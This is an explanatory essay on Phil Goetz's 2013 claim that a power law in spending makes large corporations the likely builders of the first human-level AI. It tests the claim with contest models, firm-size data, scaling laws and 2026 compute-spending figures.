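# Whether spending on the first advanced AI follows a power law, and whether that makes large corporations its likely builders

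## The 2013 claim and the terms it needs

Most forecasts about advanced artificial intelligence (AI) try to predict when a machine will match people at mental work in general. It also matters who builds that machine, because whoever does so first will decide, at least for a while, who may use it and what safeguards surround it. A government that wants a say in these decisions needs to know whether to watch a dozen companies or a million private computers.

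In September 2013 Phil Goetz, a contributor to LessWrong, an online forum on reasoning and AI, commented on who was likely to build the first human-level AI. He suggested that if spending on it follows a power law, forecasters should give large corporations more weight than lone hackers, however many hackers there are. He made the suggestion in one sentence of a comment thread and gave no data for it.

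### Goetz's post and the thread beneath it

The thread is from Goetz's *I know when the Singularity will occur*, posted on 6 September 2013, which opens with a provocation. Goetz uses "the Singularity" to mean the moment when an AI starts to rewrite its own code and grows into a superintelligence. He claimed it would happen between midnight and 5 a.m. Pacific time. He reasoned that Google would build the AI and run it on its own servers, which carry the least load at night. He estimated that his claim provided 2.3 bits of information. Being certain of a five-hour window in a 24-hour day provides only log₂(24/5), or 2.26 bits, so a commenter remarked that he had claimed slightly more than certainty.

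Goetz declared that the race was over and Google had won. The company had the most computing capacity, the most experience in spreading work across many machines, the best collection of researchers, and the largest stores of online data and scanned books. Someone who received a billion dollars that day would still be 15 years and about $299 billion behind.

Readers disliked the post, which an archived listing of the forum shows with 28 comments and a score of minus 16. A commenter who wrote software at Google doubted that the company's servers sat idle at night and expected any AI team there to have a large allocation of machines at all hours. Another recalled that Microsoft and IBM had each once looked like the winner. Goetz replied that neither had ever acted as though AI was its goal.

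In a passage marked as an addition, Goetz withdrew most of the prediction, holding only that Google was more likely to win than any other single candidate. A commenter answered with a lottery of a thousand tickets, in which one person holds ten and everybody else holds one. The person with ten is the most likely winner but has only a 1 percent chance. When pressed for his own probability that Google would start a Singularity, given that one came before 2040, Goetz declined and called the figure a digression.

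He instead wanted readers to ask what the probability distribution is over the capital investment that will produce the first AI of average human level. He expected large investments to dominate this distribution, as they had with the moon landing and the human genome. His broader interest was takeoff, the transition from the first AI to far more capable systems, which he thought would be slower if the first AI already filled a corporation's data centres.

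In his reply to the Google programmer, Goetz considered it "very possible" that spending on the first AI follows a power law. From this he inferred that large corporations dominate the distribution, and that scenarios about them deserve more weight than scenarios about lone hackers, "no matter how many of those hackers there are". He gave no exponent or fitted curve.

A commenter in the same thread argued that the hard part of AI is the algorithm, and that Google's computers would help mainly after somebody already had an AI and wanted it to grow quickly. If so, spending would have little effect on who builds the first advanced AI. Goetz had already qualified his claim in the post, writing that powerful graphics cards in ordinary computers could change the scenario completely within ten years.

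### Power laws and heavy tails

Adults differ little in height. Nobody is ten times as tall as anybody else, and the tallest person in a crowd adds almost nothing to its total height. Cities are another matter: a few hold many millions of people, while thousands of towns hold a few thousand each. City sizes come close to a power law, a distribution in which the share of cases above size *x* falls as *x* to the power of minus alpha. In symbols, if *m* is the smallest size in the set, then

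P(size > *x*) = (*m*/*x*)^α.

The number alpha is the tail exponent, and it fixes how quickly large cases thin out.

A smaller tail exponent means that the largest cases hold a larger share of the total. In an invented country with 1,000 places of at least 10,000 people and a tail exponent of 1, each tenfold rise in size divides the count by ten, so 100 places have at least 100,000 people, ten have at least a million, and one has at least ten million. With an exponent of 2, each tenfold rise divides the count by a hundred, so only ten places have at least 100,000 people, and probably none has a million.

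"Heavy-tailed" is a broader term for any distribution in which a few very large cases hold much of the total, whether or not the count falls by the same factor at every step. Spending on AI could therefore be heavy-tailed without following a power law. The difference may matter little for Goetz's purpose, since he needs the spending figures to show that a few builders hold most of the money.

A power law can also be easy to misread, because most places can be small while most people live in large ones. In the invented country, with the exponent at 1, nine in ten places have fewer than 100,000 people, but about seven in ten people live in the hundred larger places (if the second city has half the population of the first, the third a third, and so on).

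### Three distributions in one sentence

Goetz's claim is about the probability distribution of what the first AI will cost, a single future outcome that nobody can observe in advance. It depends on a distribution of budgets (what each would-be builder spends) and a distribution of chances (how likely a builder is to come first given what it spends). Researchers can at least try to measure budgets, but the link from budget to chance is much harder to establish because the first AI will be built only once.

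The probability that the first AI will have cost a given amount is the number of projects with that budget multiplied by each one's chance of being first. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one corporation spends $10 billion and a million hackers spend $10,000 each, for the same total. If money makes no difference, the corporation's chance of being first is one in 1,000,001. If chance is proportional to spending, the corporation's chance is one half, and another million hackers would reduce it to a third.

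So the number of hackers matters unless a project with a small budget has practically no chance of success. Such projects may have no chance, but a power law in budgets can't show this, because it doesn't describe how the chance of success depends on spending.

Taken literally, as a statement about what the first AI will cost, a power law is evidence against large corporations being the likely builders. The first AI is a single draw from the distribution, and most draws from a power law are small. With a tail exponent of 1, there is a 90% chance that the cost is within a factor of ten of the minimum. Goetz moves from "power law" to "dominated by large corporations" as if the share of money and the share of probability were the same thing. They are the same if the power law describes budgets and each builder's chance of being first is proportional to its budget. He may well have meant this,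 and it is the more defensible version of the claim, but his comment doesn't state the premise that a builder's chance is proportional to its budget.

### Which dollars count

The cost of an AI is ambiguous. Today's leading systems are models, which are very large sets of numbers (parameters) that computers adjust step by step until the model's output fits its training data. Compute is the processing used to train, test or run a model, and developers measure it in arithmetic operations or in dollars. A training run is the single computation that produces a model. A frontier model is among the most capable at its release.

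For a sense of scale, OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra, the frontier model it launched on 3 September 2026, on more than 100,000 of Nvidia's Grace Blackwell processors, according to *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived'* (Revell, 2026).

The final training run is only part of the cost of building an AI. The builder also pays for earlier experiments and discarded versions, and for staff salaries throughout. "What the first AI cost" could therefore mean the cost of the final run, the whole project, or everything its builder spent over the years to be in a position to try. Goetz's phrase "capital investment" suggests one of the wider counts, but his $299 billion figure doesn't estimate any of them. It matches the $300 billion market value he gives for Google in the thread, minus the newcomer's $1 billion, and a company's market value is not its spending on AI.

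Spending is harder to count when one party builds on another's model. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, a test report from ARC Prize, the foundation behind a well-known series of reasoning benchmarks, describes Astra working inside an outside testing partner's software, where it could run code and wrote its own maze solvers and planners. ARC Prize treats those results as the combined performance of the model and its tools. A small team that reached the milestone this way would have a small budget only if the total excluded what the model's developer had paid.

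### The milestone, and whether it has passed

In the 2013 claim, "the first AI" means the first system about as capable as an average human across most mental work. Goetz applied the same standard to every builder, so a clever program on a desktop and a crude one that fills a data centre both count if their effective intelligence is the same. Such a system is now more often called artificial general intelligence (AGI), but that term has no agreed threshold, and in 2026 several prominent people applied it to existing systems.

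*Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, a comment in *Nature* by four academics (Chen, Belkin and colleagues, 2026), argued early in the year that it does. Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* quotes their view that artificial systems are generally intelligent "by reasonable standards". Jensen Huang, then chief executive of Nvidia, announced in September, after Astra's launch, that AGI had arrived. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said at that launch that people might one day date AGI to about this time and perhaps to this model, as Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports. Huang and Brockman both have a commercial interest in whether AGI has arrived.

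AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out that neither executive named a definition or a test, and adds that no generally accepted empirical test exists. Analysts who state their criteria still disagree. Diario TI's *¿Es GPT-6 Astra una AGI?* (2026) reports that the consultancy Forrester classes Astra as an early form of "competent AGI" that needs close supervision, while the AGI Society finds the published evidence insufficient.

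"Competent" is also a level on a scale that researchers at Google DeepMind proposed. It is the level closest to Goetz's milestone because it requires the performance of a median skilled adult over a wide range of non-physical tasks. Todd notes in *Do we already have AGI?* that the DeepMind researchers still placed AI one level lower, at "emerging", in their 2025 update, which predates the models of 2026.

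Some of the doubts apply a higher standard than Goetz's. ARC Prize, which says it does not claim that Astra is AGI, defines the term as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. In November 2026 Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *AI #195* that AI capable of all remote work might arrive within a year. When Elon Musk announced the same month that superintelligence had come, the AI researcher Yann LeCun objected that no car yet drives itself in all conditions and that robots cannot do what an eight-year-old can (NDTV, *AI's Mathematical Feat Sparks Superintelligence Debate Between Elon Musk, AI 'Godfather'*, 2026). A person could accept all these points and still hold that some existing system matches an average human at most mental work. The AGI Society's complaint about missing evidence is harder to set aside, because nobody has directly evaluated Astra on several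 of the abilities that researchers have proposed as tests.

Who was first depends on where one draws the line. Huang's September announcement was his second of the year, and TechSpot's *Jensen Huang declares AGI has arrived, again, and again he's selling GPUs* notes that the earlier one cited the popularity of AI agents, programs that carry out tasks for a user. Brockman has been no more exact. He said in an interview, which 卜 summarises in Chinese in *OpenAI总裁：Astra是首个“在10万块GPU上训练的模型”*, that the threshold most people have in mind might fall at OpenAI's previous model, at Astra or at the next one.

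A fixed test removes that vagueness but requires choices of its own. Suppose the milestone were a score of 97 percent on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar puzzle games that people can solve without instructions. Astra passed that mark at its launch, scoring 99.9 percent with memory features that OpenAI had designed for it. In ARC Prize's standard set-up, which is the same for every company, it scored 62.7 percent, so nobody would have reached the milestone that day. Other companies were close behind. ARC Prize's *Results* lists a Google model at 97.46 percent on 13 October and an Anthropic model at 97.72 percent on 9 November.

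Goetz argued that many failures would precede the first success, which would be only a marginal improvement on a previous failure. When contenders are that close, a slightly different threshold can change which company counts as first. Secrecy can too, because the first system to cross a threshold may not be the first that the public hears about. According to the AGI Society, for example, OpenAI credited a proposed proof of a famous problem about fluid flow to an internal model more capable than Astra.

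Brockman's three candidates all come from one very large spender, so choosing among them changes the date and the model but not the kind of builder. If the milestone were instead credited to agent software built on someone else's model, the kind of builder could change too.

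## When a power law in spending favours the largest spenders

If Goetz's power law describes what the first advanced AI will cost, large corporations are very unlikely to build it unless the tail exponent is far smaller than researchers usually find. If the law describes builders' budgets, it favours large corporations only when, as budgets increase, a builder's chance of being first rises faster than the number of builders falls.

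### If the power law describes the cost

Suppose the cost of the first AI follows a power law with a minimum of $10,000, which a hobbyist could afford, and a tail exponent alpha of 1. The median cost is then $20,000, and the chance that the first AI costs more than $1 billion is 1 in 100,000. Lowering alpha to 0.5 makes the tail much heavier but raises that chance only to about 1 in 300.

The chance passes one half only if the tail exponent alpha is below about 0.06. *Power-law distributions in empirical data* (Clauset, Shalizi and Newman, 2007), a guide to fitting and testing such distributions, reports that tail exponents usually lie between 1 and 2. (The paper gives the exponent of the probability density, which is larger by one, so its stated range is 2 to 3.) An exponent of 0.06 is also implausible because it puts more than a fifth of the probability on costs above a quadrillion dollars,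 far more than the world produces in a year.

Goetz wrote that large corporations dominate the distribution, and a heavy tail does dominate in one sense, because it can account for much of the average cost. If alpha is 1 and nothing can cost more than $100 billion, the average cost is about $161,000, eight times the median. Costs above $1 billion contribute 29 percent of that average, although their combined chance is only 1 in 100,000. Newman's *Power laws, Pareto distributions and Zipf's law* explains that if there is no cap and alpha is below 1, nearly all of the total lies in the tail, while the median remains finite. The tail therefore matters to an insurer who has agreed to pay for the first AI whatever it costs, but a forecaster who wants to know who will build it can mostly ignore the tail because such high costs are so unlikely.

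A higher minimum would make the literal claim true. With alpha at 1 and a minimum of $500 million, half of the probability lies above $1 billion. But knowing that the first AI can't cost less than $500 million is enough to rule out lone hackers without a power law.

Goetz may have meant only that he was unsure of the cost by many orders of magnitude. If every tenfold range between $10,000 and $100 billion were equally likely, the chance of a cost above $1 billion would be two in seven, or 29 percent. That is a substantial chance, but not enough for large corporations to dominate.

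### If the power law describes budgets

Suppose the budgets of everyone trying to build the first AI follow the power law, and each builder's chance of being first is proportional to its budget raised to the power of beta, the returns exponent. If beta is 0, money makes no difference. If it is 1, doubling a budget doubles the chance, and if it is 2, doubling a budget quadruples it.

Sort the builders into bands, each covering a tenfold range of budgets. If there are *N* builders and the smallest budget is *m*, the number with budgets between *b* and 10*b* is the number above *b* minus the number above 10*b*:

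*N*(*m*/*b*)^α − *N*(*m*/10*b*)^α = *N*(1 − 10^−α)(*m*/*b*)^α.

Only the last factor changes from band to band, so the number of builders falls as *b* to the power of minus alpha. Newman derives the same pattern for any set of bands that widen by a constant factor. The average chance of a builder in the band, meanwhile, rises as *b* to the power of beta. Multiplying the number of builders by the chance of each gives the band's total weight:

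weight of band ∝ *b*^(β − α).

Each step up to the next band therefore multiplies the weight by 10^(β − α). If β is greater than α, the weight increases with spending, and the likely builders are the largest spenders, the organisations that spend billions of dollars a year on frontier AI. If β is less than α, the weight is concentrated in the lowest-spending bands. If the two are equal, every band has the same chance of containing the winner.

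In this example, about ten million builders have budgets between $10,000 and $100 billion, with a tail exponent of 1. The table gives each band's share of the total chance at three values of beta.

| Budget | Builders | β = 0.5 | β = 1 | β = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10,000 to $100,000 | 9,000,000 | 68% | 14% | 0.07% |
| $100,000 to $1 million | 900,000 | 22% | 14% | 0.2% |
| $1 million to $10 million | 90,000 | 7% | 14% | 0.7% |
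| $10 million to $100 million | 9,000 | 2% | 14% | 2% |
| $100 million to $1 billion | 900 | 0.7% | 14% | 7% |
| $1 billion to $10 billion | 90 | 0.2% | 14% | 22% |
| $10 billion to $100 billion | 9 | 0.07% | 14% | 68% |

With the same budgets in each case, the 99 builders with more than $1 billion account for 90 percent of the chance of building the first advanced AI when beta is 1.5, 29 percent when it is 1, and 0.3 percent when it is 0.5.

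Even at a beta of 0.5, a builder with more money has a better chance of building the first advanced AI. The chance is about 1 in 13,000 for a builder in the top band and about 1 in 13 million for one in the bottom band. The bottom band still has most of the total probability because it has a million times as many builders as the top band.

Near the balance point, a small change in beta greatly changes the largest spenders' share. In this example, the top two bands hold 29 percent of the total when beta equals alpha, and half once beta exceeds alpha by about 0.12. Their share at exact balance also depends on who counts as a would-be builder. If nobody with less than $1 million is seriously trying, five bands remain and the top two hold 40 percent.

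### What contest models imply about beta

Economists call a situation a contest when each participant spends effort or money to raise its chance of winning a prize. They use contest functions to turn everybody's spending into probabilities. Jia, Skaperdas and Vaidya, in *Contest Functions*, review the main forms, of which the most common is the one that the economist Gordon Tullock used in 1980 to study lobbying for political favours. For builder *i* among *n* builders it is

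*p*ᵢ = *b*ᵢ^β / (*b*₁^β + *b*₂^β + … + *b*ₙ^β),

which is the rule behind the table. As beta approaches zero, the contest becomes a lottery in which every entrant has one ticket. As beta grows without limit, the biggest spender wins for certain.

Between these extremes, a lower beta means that luck matters more compared with money. Jia and colleagues describe a derivation in which each contestant's performance is its spending multiplied by a random factor, and the best performance wins. If the random factors follow a particular distribution, the result is Tullock's formula, and beta determines how widely the factors vary. At a beta of 1, a project at the 90th percentile of luck gets about 22 times as much performance from each dollar as one at the 10th percentile. The ratio is nearly 480 at a beta of 0.5 and about 8 at 1.5. Believing that one insight could be worth a thousandfold increase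 in budget therefore amounts to believing that beta is low.

Two models of research connect the formula to inventions. Michael Baye and Heidrun Hoppe, whose 2003 work Jia and colleagues summarise, first consider a tournament in which each firm pays for independent trials. Each trial yields a design of random quality, and the firm with the best design wins. Every trial is equally likely to produce the best design, so a firm that runs ten of a thousand trials has a 1 percent chance of winning. Firms buy trials at a fixed price, so beta is 1.

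Baye and Hoppe use a patent race to model competition to be first rather than best. Each firm's spending determines its rate of discovery, meaning its chance of succeeding in the next short interval if nobody has succeeded yet. A firm's chance of being first is its own rate divided by the sum of all the firms' rates. When the firms barely discount the future, the race is equivalent to Tullock's contest with a beta of at most 1.

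With a tail exponent of 1, these models give the largest spenders at most the 29 percent in the middle column of the table. But the limit on beta in the patent race comes from Baye and Hoppe's assumption that each extra dollar adds no more to the rate of discovery than the dollar before it, and nobody has shown that this holds for AI.

A large fixed cost would break that assumption. Suppose a project must spend $1 billion before its first useful trial, and its chance of success then rises in proportion to any further spending. A builder with $11 billion has ten times the chance of a builder with $2 billion, for five and a half times the budget, which corresponds to a beta of about 1.35. Between $11 billion and $101 billion, beta is only about 1.04. A fixed cost therefore excludes small builders and puts those just above the threshold at a disadvantage, but among very large builders the chance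 of success is nearly proportional to budget. The example also shows that beta can vary with budget.

A beta below 1 needs an explanation too, because a corporation could in principle imitate the hackers. It could divide $10 billion among a million independent teams and have the same chance of success as a million people with $10,000 each. If beta were 0.5, a corporation would multiply its chance by ten by dividing its budget among 100 independent teams. So if beta is below 1, something must prevent corporations from doing this. Perhaps they can't hire the people with the best ideas, or their managers would push all the teams towards the same approach.

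If beta is above 1, small builders have a reason to combine. At 1.5, a thousand hackers who pooled their money would have about 32 times the total chance they have working separately. A high beta might therefore change the distribution of budgets as well, since people who understood the odds would join a large project or give up.

Estimating beta from past contests is difficult, partly because of endogeneity, which Jia and colleagues list among the problems. Investors give more money to projects that already look promising, so past winners may have had large budgets because they were good. If so, a company that doubled its spending without improving its project would gain less than the historical record suggests. This matters more to a finance director than to a forecaster, who needs only the association between budget and success.

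### Whether the number of hackers matters

Goetz wanted corporations to have more weight "no matter how many" hackers there are. The number of people with $10,000 each needed to match the weight of one $10 billion corporation is a million raised to the power of beta. That is 1,000 people at a beta of 0.5, a million at 1 and a billion at 1.5. Above a beta of about 1.65, the number exceeds the world's population.

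So the phrase is close to true in practice if beta is high enough. To hold for any supply of hackers, it needs something that Tullock's formula leaves out.

A minimum cost that hackers can't reach would favour large spenders. If no project with less than $100 million can succeed, the four lowest bands in the table have no chance, and another million hackers wouldn't change the odds. The largest spenders would still share the chance of success with the 900 builders in the band below. They would hold two-thirds of it at a beta of 1 but only 29 percent at 0.5, where the likely winner is a company with a few hundred million dollars.

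Duplication could also favour the largest spenders. Tullock's formula assumes that the odds between two contestants don't depend on who else takes part, and this fails when contestants copy one another. Suppose that a million hackers, using the same papers and published code, pursue only a thousand distinct approaches, and that everyone with the same approach succeeds or fails together. At a beta of 1, their combined efforts then count as $10 million of spending instead of $10 billion, and a $10 billion corporation facing them alone has a 99.9 percent chance of winning. Another million hackers would reduce that chance only if they brought new approaches. However, a corporation's own teams can also duplicate one another's work or repeat what its rivals are doing.

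In a weaker sense, hackers also hardly affect a corporation's chance of success when nobody is likely to succeed. Jia and colleagues describe a version of the formula, suited to patent races, that adds a constant to the denominator to allow for the chance that nobody wins. Suppose that over some period the corporation has a 1 percent chance of building the first AI, a million hackers together have a 1 percent chance, and there is a 98 percent chance that nobody succeeds. If another million hackers join, the corporation's chance falls only to 0.99 percent. But the hackers' chance nearly doubles, so if somebody succeeds, the corporation wins one time in three instead of one time in two. Goetz was comparing scenarios in which somebody succeeds, so the number of hackers still matters to his comparison.

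Everyone who tries may have some chance of winning by luck, however little they spend. *Contest success functions with luck* (Yu, 2025) gives a set of axioms that extends Tullock's function to include this kind of luck. A simple version, which Jia and colleagues mention, adds a constant to each contestant's weight. In the ten-million-builder example, the budgets total about $1.6 trillion. If entering the contest is worth as much as an extra $1 million of spending, the constant adds $10 trillion. Even at a beta of 1, the bottom band's share then rises from 14 to about 80 percent. If entering is worth only $10,000, the constant adds $100 billion and changes little. The number of hackers therefore matters most if a good idea is worth far more than a hacker's budget and is about as likely to occur to a hacker as to a corporation.

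### Firm sizes as a benchmark for alpha

Company sizes offer a rough benchmark for alpha. In *U.S. Firm Sizes are Zipf Distributed* (2001), Robert Axtell, an economist then at the Brookings Institution, analysed 1997 census data on about 5.5 million American firms. He reported a tail exponent of 1.008 when measuring size by employees and 1.039 by revenue. Including another 15.5 million businesses with no employees, mostly self-employed people, lowered the employee-based exponent only to 0.963.

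Axtell's data contain 14,903 firms with 365 to 1,093 employees, 4,909 firms about three times as large, and 1,657 about three times as large again, so the three size classes employ similar numbers of people in total. If AI budgets had the same distribution, each class would be about equally likely to contain the winner when a firm's chance is proportional to its spending, and any beta noticeably above 1 would favour the largest spenders. AI budgets may well have a different exponent, since most firms don't try to build AI.

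*On the U.S. Firm and Establishment Size Distributions* (Kondo, Lewis and Stella, 2018), a later paper, disputes the benchmark itself. It used confidential census records of every private non-farm firm with at least one employee. The best-fitting power law had an exponent of about 0.6 in each of the five census years examined between 1982 and 2012. An exponent of 0.6 would strengthen Goetz's argument, because in the seven-band example, at a beta of 1, it raises the share of builders with more than $1 billion from 29 to 84 percent.

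But Kondo and colleagues also found that a lognormal distribution fitted firm sizes better than a power law, even far into the upper tail. In the published version, *Heavy tailed but not Zipf* (2023), Kondo, Lewis and Stella prefer a combination in which firm size is the product of a lognormal quantity and a power-law quantity. In the 2018 paper, the power-law part of that combination had an exponent well above 1, which would favour small builders if each builder's chance were proportional to its budget. The same firms can therefore support a forecast that favours large or small builders, depending on the curve, so a forecaster who uses an exponent from them should first check that a power law fits.

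### Telling a power law from a lognormal

A quantity is lognormal if its logarithm follows a bell curve. Lognormal distributions often arise when many random factors multiply together, as when a firm grows by a random percentage each year. Like power laws, they can be heavy-tailed.

The usual way to look for a power law is to plot the number of cases against their size, with both axes logarithmic. A power law gives a straight line. A lognormal gives a parabola, because the logarithm of its density is

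constant − ln *x* − (ln *x* − μ)²/2σ²,

where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of ln *x*. If σ is large the parabola is wide, and a short stretch of it is nearly straight. The slope at any point corresponds to a tail exponent of (ln *x* − μ)/σ², which rises by 2.3/σ² with each tenfold increase in size. With σ at 4, that is a rise of only 0.14, which random scatter can easily hide.

Clauset and colleagues demonstrated the problem by drawing 100 values each from a power law, a lognormal and an exponential distribution, the last of which has a much thinner tail. All three samples looked roughly straight on the logarithmic plot, so a straight line is necessary for a power law but not sufficient. They also warned against estimating the exponent by fitting a line to such a plot, as Axtell did.

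One recommended procedure for testing whether data follow a power law has three steps. The researcher first estimates the exponent and the size above which the power law begins. For a known minimum *m* and *n* observed cases, the best estimate of the tail exponent is *n* divided by the sum of ln(*x*/*m*) over all the cases. The researcher then generates many artificial samples from the fitted power law and measures how far each one strays from its own best fit, rejecting the power law if no more than 10 percent of them stray further than the real data do. Finally, the researcher uses a likelihood ratio test to compare how probable the observed data would be under the power law and under rivals such as the lognormal.

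Clauset and colleagues applied this procedure to 24 data sets that other researchers had thought might follow power laws. Seventeen were consistent with a power law, but the tests ruled out a lognormal distribution for only one data set, the sizes of files sent over the web, and those didn't fit a power law either. They found the power law truly convincing only for word frequencies in *Moby Dick*. For almost a dozen data sets, a power law that bends downwards at the largest sizes fitted better than a pure one. The distribution of AI budgets might bend in the same way, since no company can spend more than it can raise.

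In their data on American cities, the power law fitted only places with more than about 52,000 people, which were 580 of the 19,447. The exponent doesn't describe the other 97 percent. If AI budgets are similar, an exponent estimated from large companies can't tell us how many hackers are working with $10,000, and the seven-band calculation can't simply extend the line down to them.

The choice of curve can change the forecast considerably. If budgets are lognormal, weighting each builder by its budget to the power of beta gives another lognormal, with a median e^(βσ²) times the original. The weight peaks around the budget at which the rising local exponent equals beta, so neither end of the range has to dominate. Suppose the median budget is $100,000 and beta is 1. If σ is 2, the winner's median budget is about $5.5 million, and the chance that the winner has more than $1 billion is 0.5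 percent. If σ is 3, the median is about $810 million and the chance is 47 percent.

A forecaster can list the largest spenders' budgets and add them up without knowing whether spending follows a power law. A fitted curve is useful for estimating spending by builders that nobody has counted and future budgets larger than any so far, but it is least reliable in those cases. Clauset and colleagues note that two curves that fit the observed range equally well can differ enormously beyond it, and that samples of 100 or fewer are too small for their test to distinguish a power law from a lognormal. Even if a power law is the right curve, a small sample leaves its exponent uncertain. The standard error is roughly the exponent divided by the square root of the number of budgets, so an exponent of 1 estimated from a dozen budgets would have a standard error of about 0.29. In the seven-band example,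 a difference of 0.12 in the exponent raised the largest spenders' share from 29 percent to half.

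## The case that the largest spenders will be first

People who expect the largest spenders to build the first AI argue that money pays for compute, which improves both the models and the research behind them. In their view, better models then bring in more money and can take over some of the research. This argument doesn't depend on knowing the exact distribution of budgets.

### Scaling laws

A language model learns by predicting text, and its developers measure how far its predictions miss. A scaling law is the measured regularity by which this error falls as compute, data and model size grow. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, give a standard form from earlier research:

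*L* = *F* + γ_N *N*^(−θ_N) + γ_D *D*^(−θ_D).

Here *L* is the error, *N* the number of parameters, *D* the amount of training text, and *F* the error that remains however large the other two become. Researchers fit the remaining constants to measurements. Training takes about 6*ND* operations, so a developer with more compute can increase both *N* and *D*. If it divides the compute well between them, the removable part of the error falls roughly as a power of compute *c*:

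*L* − *F* ∝ *c*^(−*b*).

*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) reports a measured *b* of 0.093 and cites an earlier estimate of 0.154. With exponents in that range, ten times the compute eliminates only 19 to 30 percent of the removable error, and halving that error takes between 90 and 1,700 times the compute.

This power law relates a model's error to the compute used to build it, and it would hold even if every builder had the same budget. It differs from the one Goetz had in mind. Its exponent is neither alpha nor beta, although the law is relevant to beta.

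Money can still matter despite such poor returns, because a builder needs only a narrow lead to come first. If all builders used the same methods equally well, the one with the most compute would cross any threshold before the others. This is the limit of Tullock's formula as beta goes to infinity. The more builders differ in skill and luck, compared with how much they differ in compute, the further reality is from that limit.

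Mertens and colleagues measured both kinds of difference in 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025, using scores on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning. Ten times the compute multiplied the odds of a correct answer by about 2.2, enough to raise a score of 50 percent to 69 percent. They attribute 80 to 90 percent of performance differences at the frontier to compute. Training compute rose almost 5,000-fold from the best model early in their sample, Meta's Llama 2 70B, to the best at the end, OpenAI's GPT-4.5, and that increase alone would account for the whole improvement. They had to rely on outside estimates of compute for the largest proprietary models, but scaling was still the main factor when they left those models out.

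Luck and skill also vary a good deal. Among models from ten major developers, after controlling for compute, release period and developer, a model at the 90th percentile used its compute 41 times as efficiently as one at the 10th. If performance in the contest model is spending multiplied by luck, a spread of 41 corresponds to a beta of about 0.83. At that value, a million hackers with $10,000 each would together be about ten times as likely to be first as a corporation with $10 billion.

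That result depends on an assumption about extreme luck. Under Tullock's formula, luck has such a heavy tail that one of a million hackers will probably become more than a million times as efficient. If efficiency is lognormal with the same measured spread, the luckiest of the million gains a factor of only about 1,000 and still trails a corporation with ordinary luck by a factor of about 1,000. So the data favour the largest spenders unless a small builder finds a method far outside the range that Mertens and colleagues observed.

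### Compute for experiments

Developers also use compute to search for better methods. *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), an essay by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, argues that researchers often need a lot of compute to find out whether an idea works at scale. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research and development compute in 2024. Only 9.6 percent of that went to the final training runs of released models. The rest went to experiments, synthetic data, basic research and similar work. Two much smaller Chinese companies also spent most of their research compute budgets on work other than final runs. Over a year, MiniMax spent $141 million, with 22.6 percent going to final runs, and Z.ai spent $216 million, with 12.3 percent going to final runs.

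A builder that can only run small experiments may also misjudge what it finds. Gundlach and colleagues compared the transformer, the design behind today's leading language models, with the LSTM, the older design it displaced. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to reach a modest level of accuracy, and 29 times as much to reach a more demanding one. Extrapolating to the compute budgets of 2023, they estimate that even an early transformer, which balanced data and parameters less well than later ones, had an advantage of about 350 times. Someone testing both designs on a desktop computer would have seen a useful improvement but not how large it would become. Gundlach and colleagues add that some methods might make small models worse and large ones better, in which case a small builder would discard them.

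Their largest transformer had only 29 million parameters, so the figure of 350 is a long extrapolation and is sensitive to the exponent they measured for the LSTM. The size of the effect is therefore less certain than its direction.

Epoch AI observes that modern language models, scaling laws and reasoning models (which work through a problem at length before answering) all came from Google or OpenAI. This is a short list, and Epoch concedes that the inventors may not have needed their employers' compute. They may have worked there because the pay was good. Early-career researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn about twice as much as those at the Chinese company DeepSeek, even after adjusting for living costs. Whether compute or pay explains the pattern, having more money helps.

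Epoch thinks the companies with the most compute will probably innovate faster. Companies that lack compute could innovate faster instead, because they must economise and may try risky methods that a large laboratory avoids when a failed training run would cost it much more.

Denain and Wu point out that followers can avoid much of the cost of experiments by learning what worked for the leader. But the first builder of advanced AI has nobody to copy for the last step.

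### Revenue and automated research

A leading model attracts customers, whose payments help fund its successor. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* reports that OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly three times its 2025 budget, and that Anthropic has sought more compute in response to rapidly growing demand. Hobbyists have no comparable way to increase their budgets. The largest spenders' advantage in money will therefore grow each year until the first AI arrives, unless the number of small builders grows fast enough to offset it.

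However, revenue from customers doesn't yet cover the full cost. Epoch's essay on compute gaps gives research spending as the main reason AI companies were not yet profitable in April 2026. The cycle therefore depends on investors continuing to make up the difference, and the largest spenders would be hurt most if investors lost confidence.

Research has also needed skilled people, who are scarcer than processors. AI systems that can do research would let a company turn compute into research labour by running more copies. The laboratories say this has begun. Anthropic reported in September 2026 that its model Claude led 26 percent of the company's AI research and development in August, up from under 1 percent in February. OpenAI announced the same month that one of its systems could do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, though people still set the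 priorities. Both companies were reporting their own measurements, and Anthropic's relied on ratings by its own models.

In April, Epoch had judged the gains from such systems "maybe noticeable but not game-changing", but expected that to change within a few years. It also noted that the systems could widen the capability gap even if the compute gap stayed the same.

Outsiders can rent many of the same models, which weakens the largest spenders' advantage. But a company with a thousand times the compute of a small builder can run far more copies of a rented model, and it may keep its own best model for internal use. Automated researchers still need compute for their experiments, so they make a large stock of processors more valuable.

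### Why falling costs don't ensure that a small builder comes first

The cost of reaching any given level of AI performance falls over time, which seems to favour small builders. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, explain why it need not make them first. In their model, an investment of *i* dollars buys a compute budget *b* = *f*_h(*i*), where *f*_h reflects the price of hardware. Algorithms turn that compute into performance, *p* = *f*_a(*b*). Together these give

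*p* = *f*_a(*f*_h(*i*)) = *f*_c(*i*).

As hardware becomes cheaper and algorithms improve, *f*_c rises at every level of investment. A given level of performance then costs less, which Pilz and colleagues call the access effect, and a given budget buys better performance, which they call the performance effect. The largest investors also benefit from the performance effect, so they are the first to reach capabilities that nobody could previously afford.

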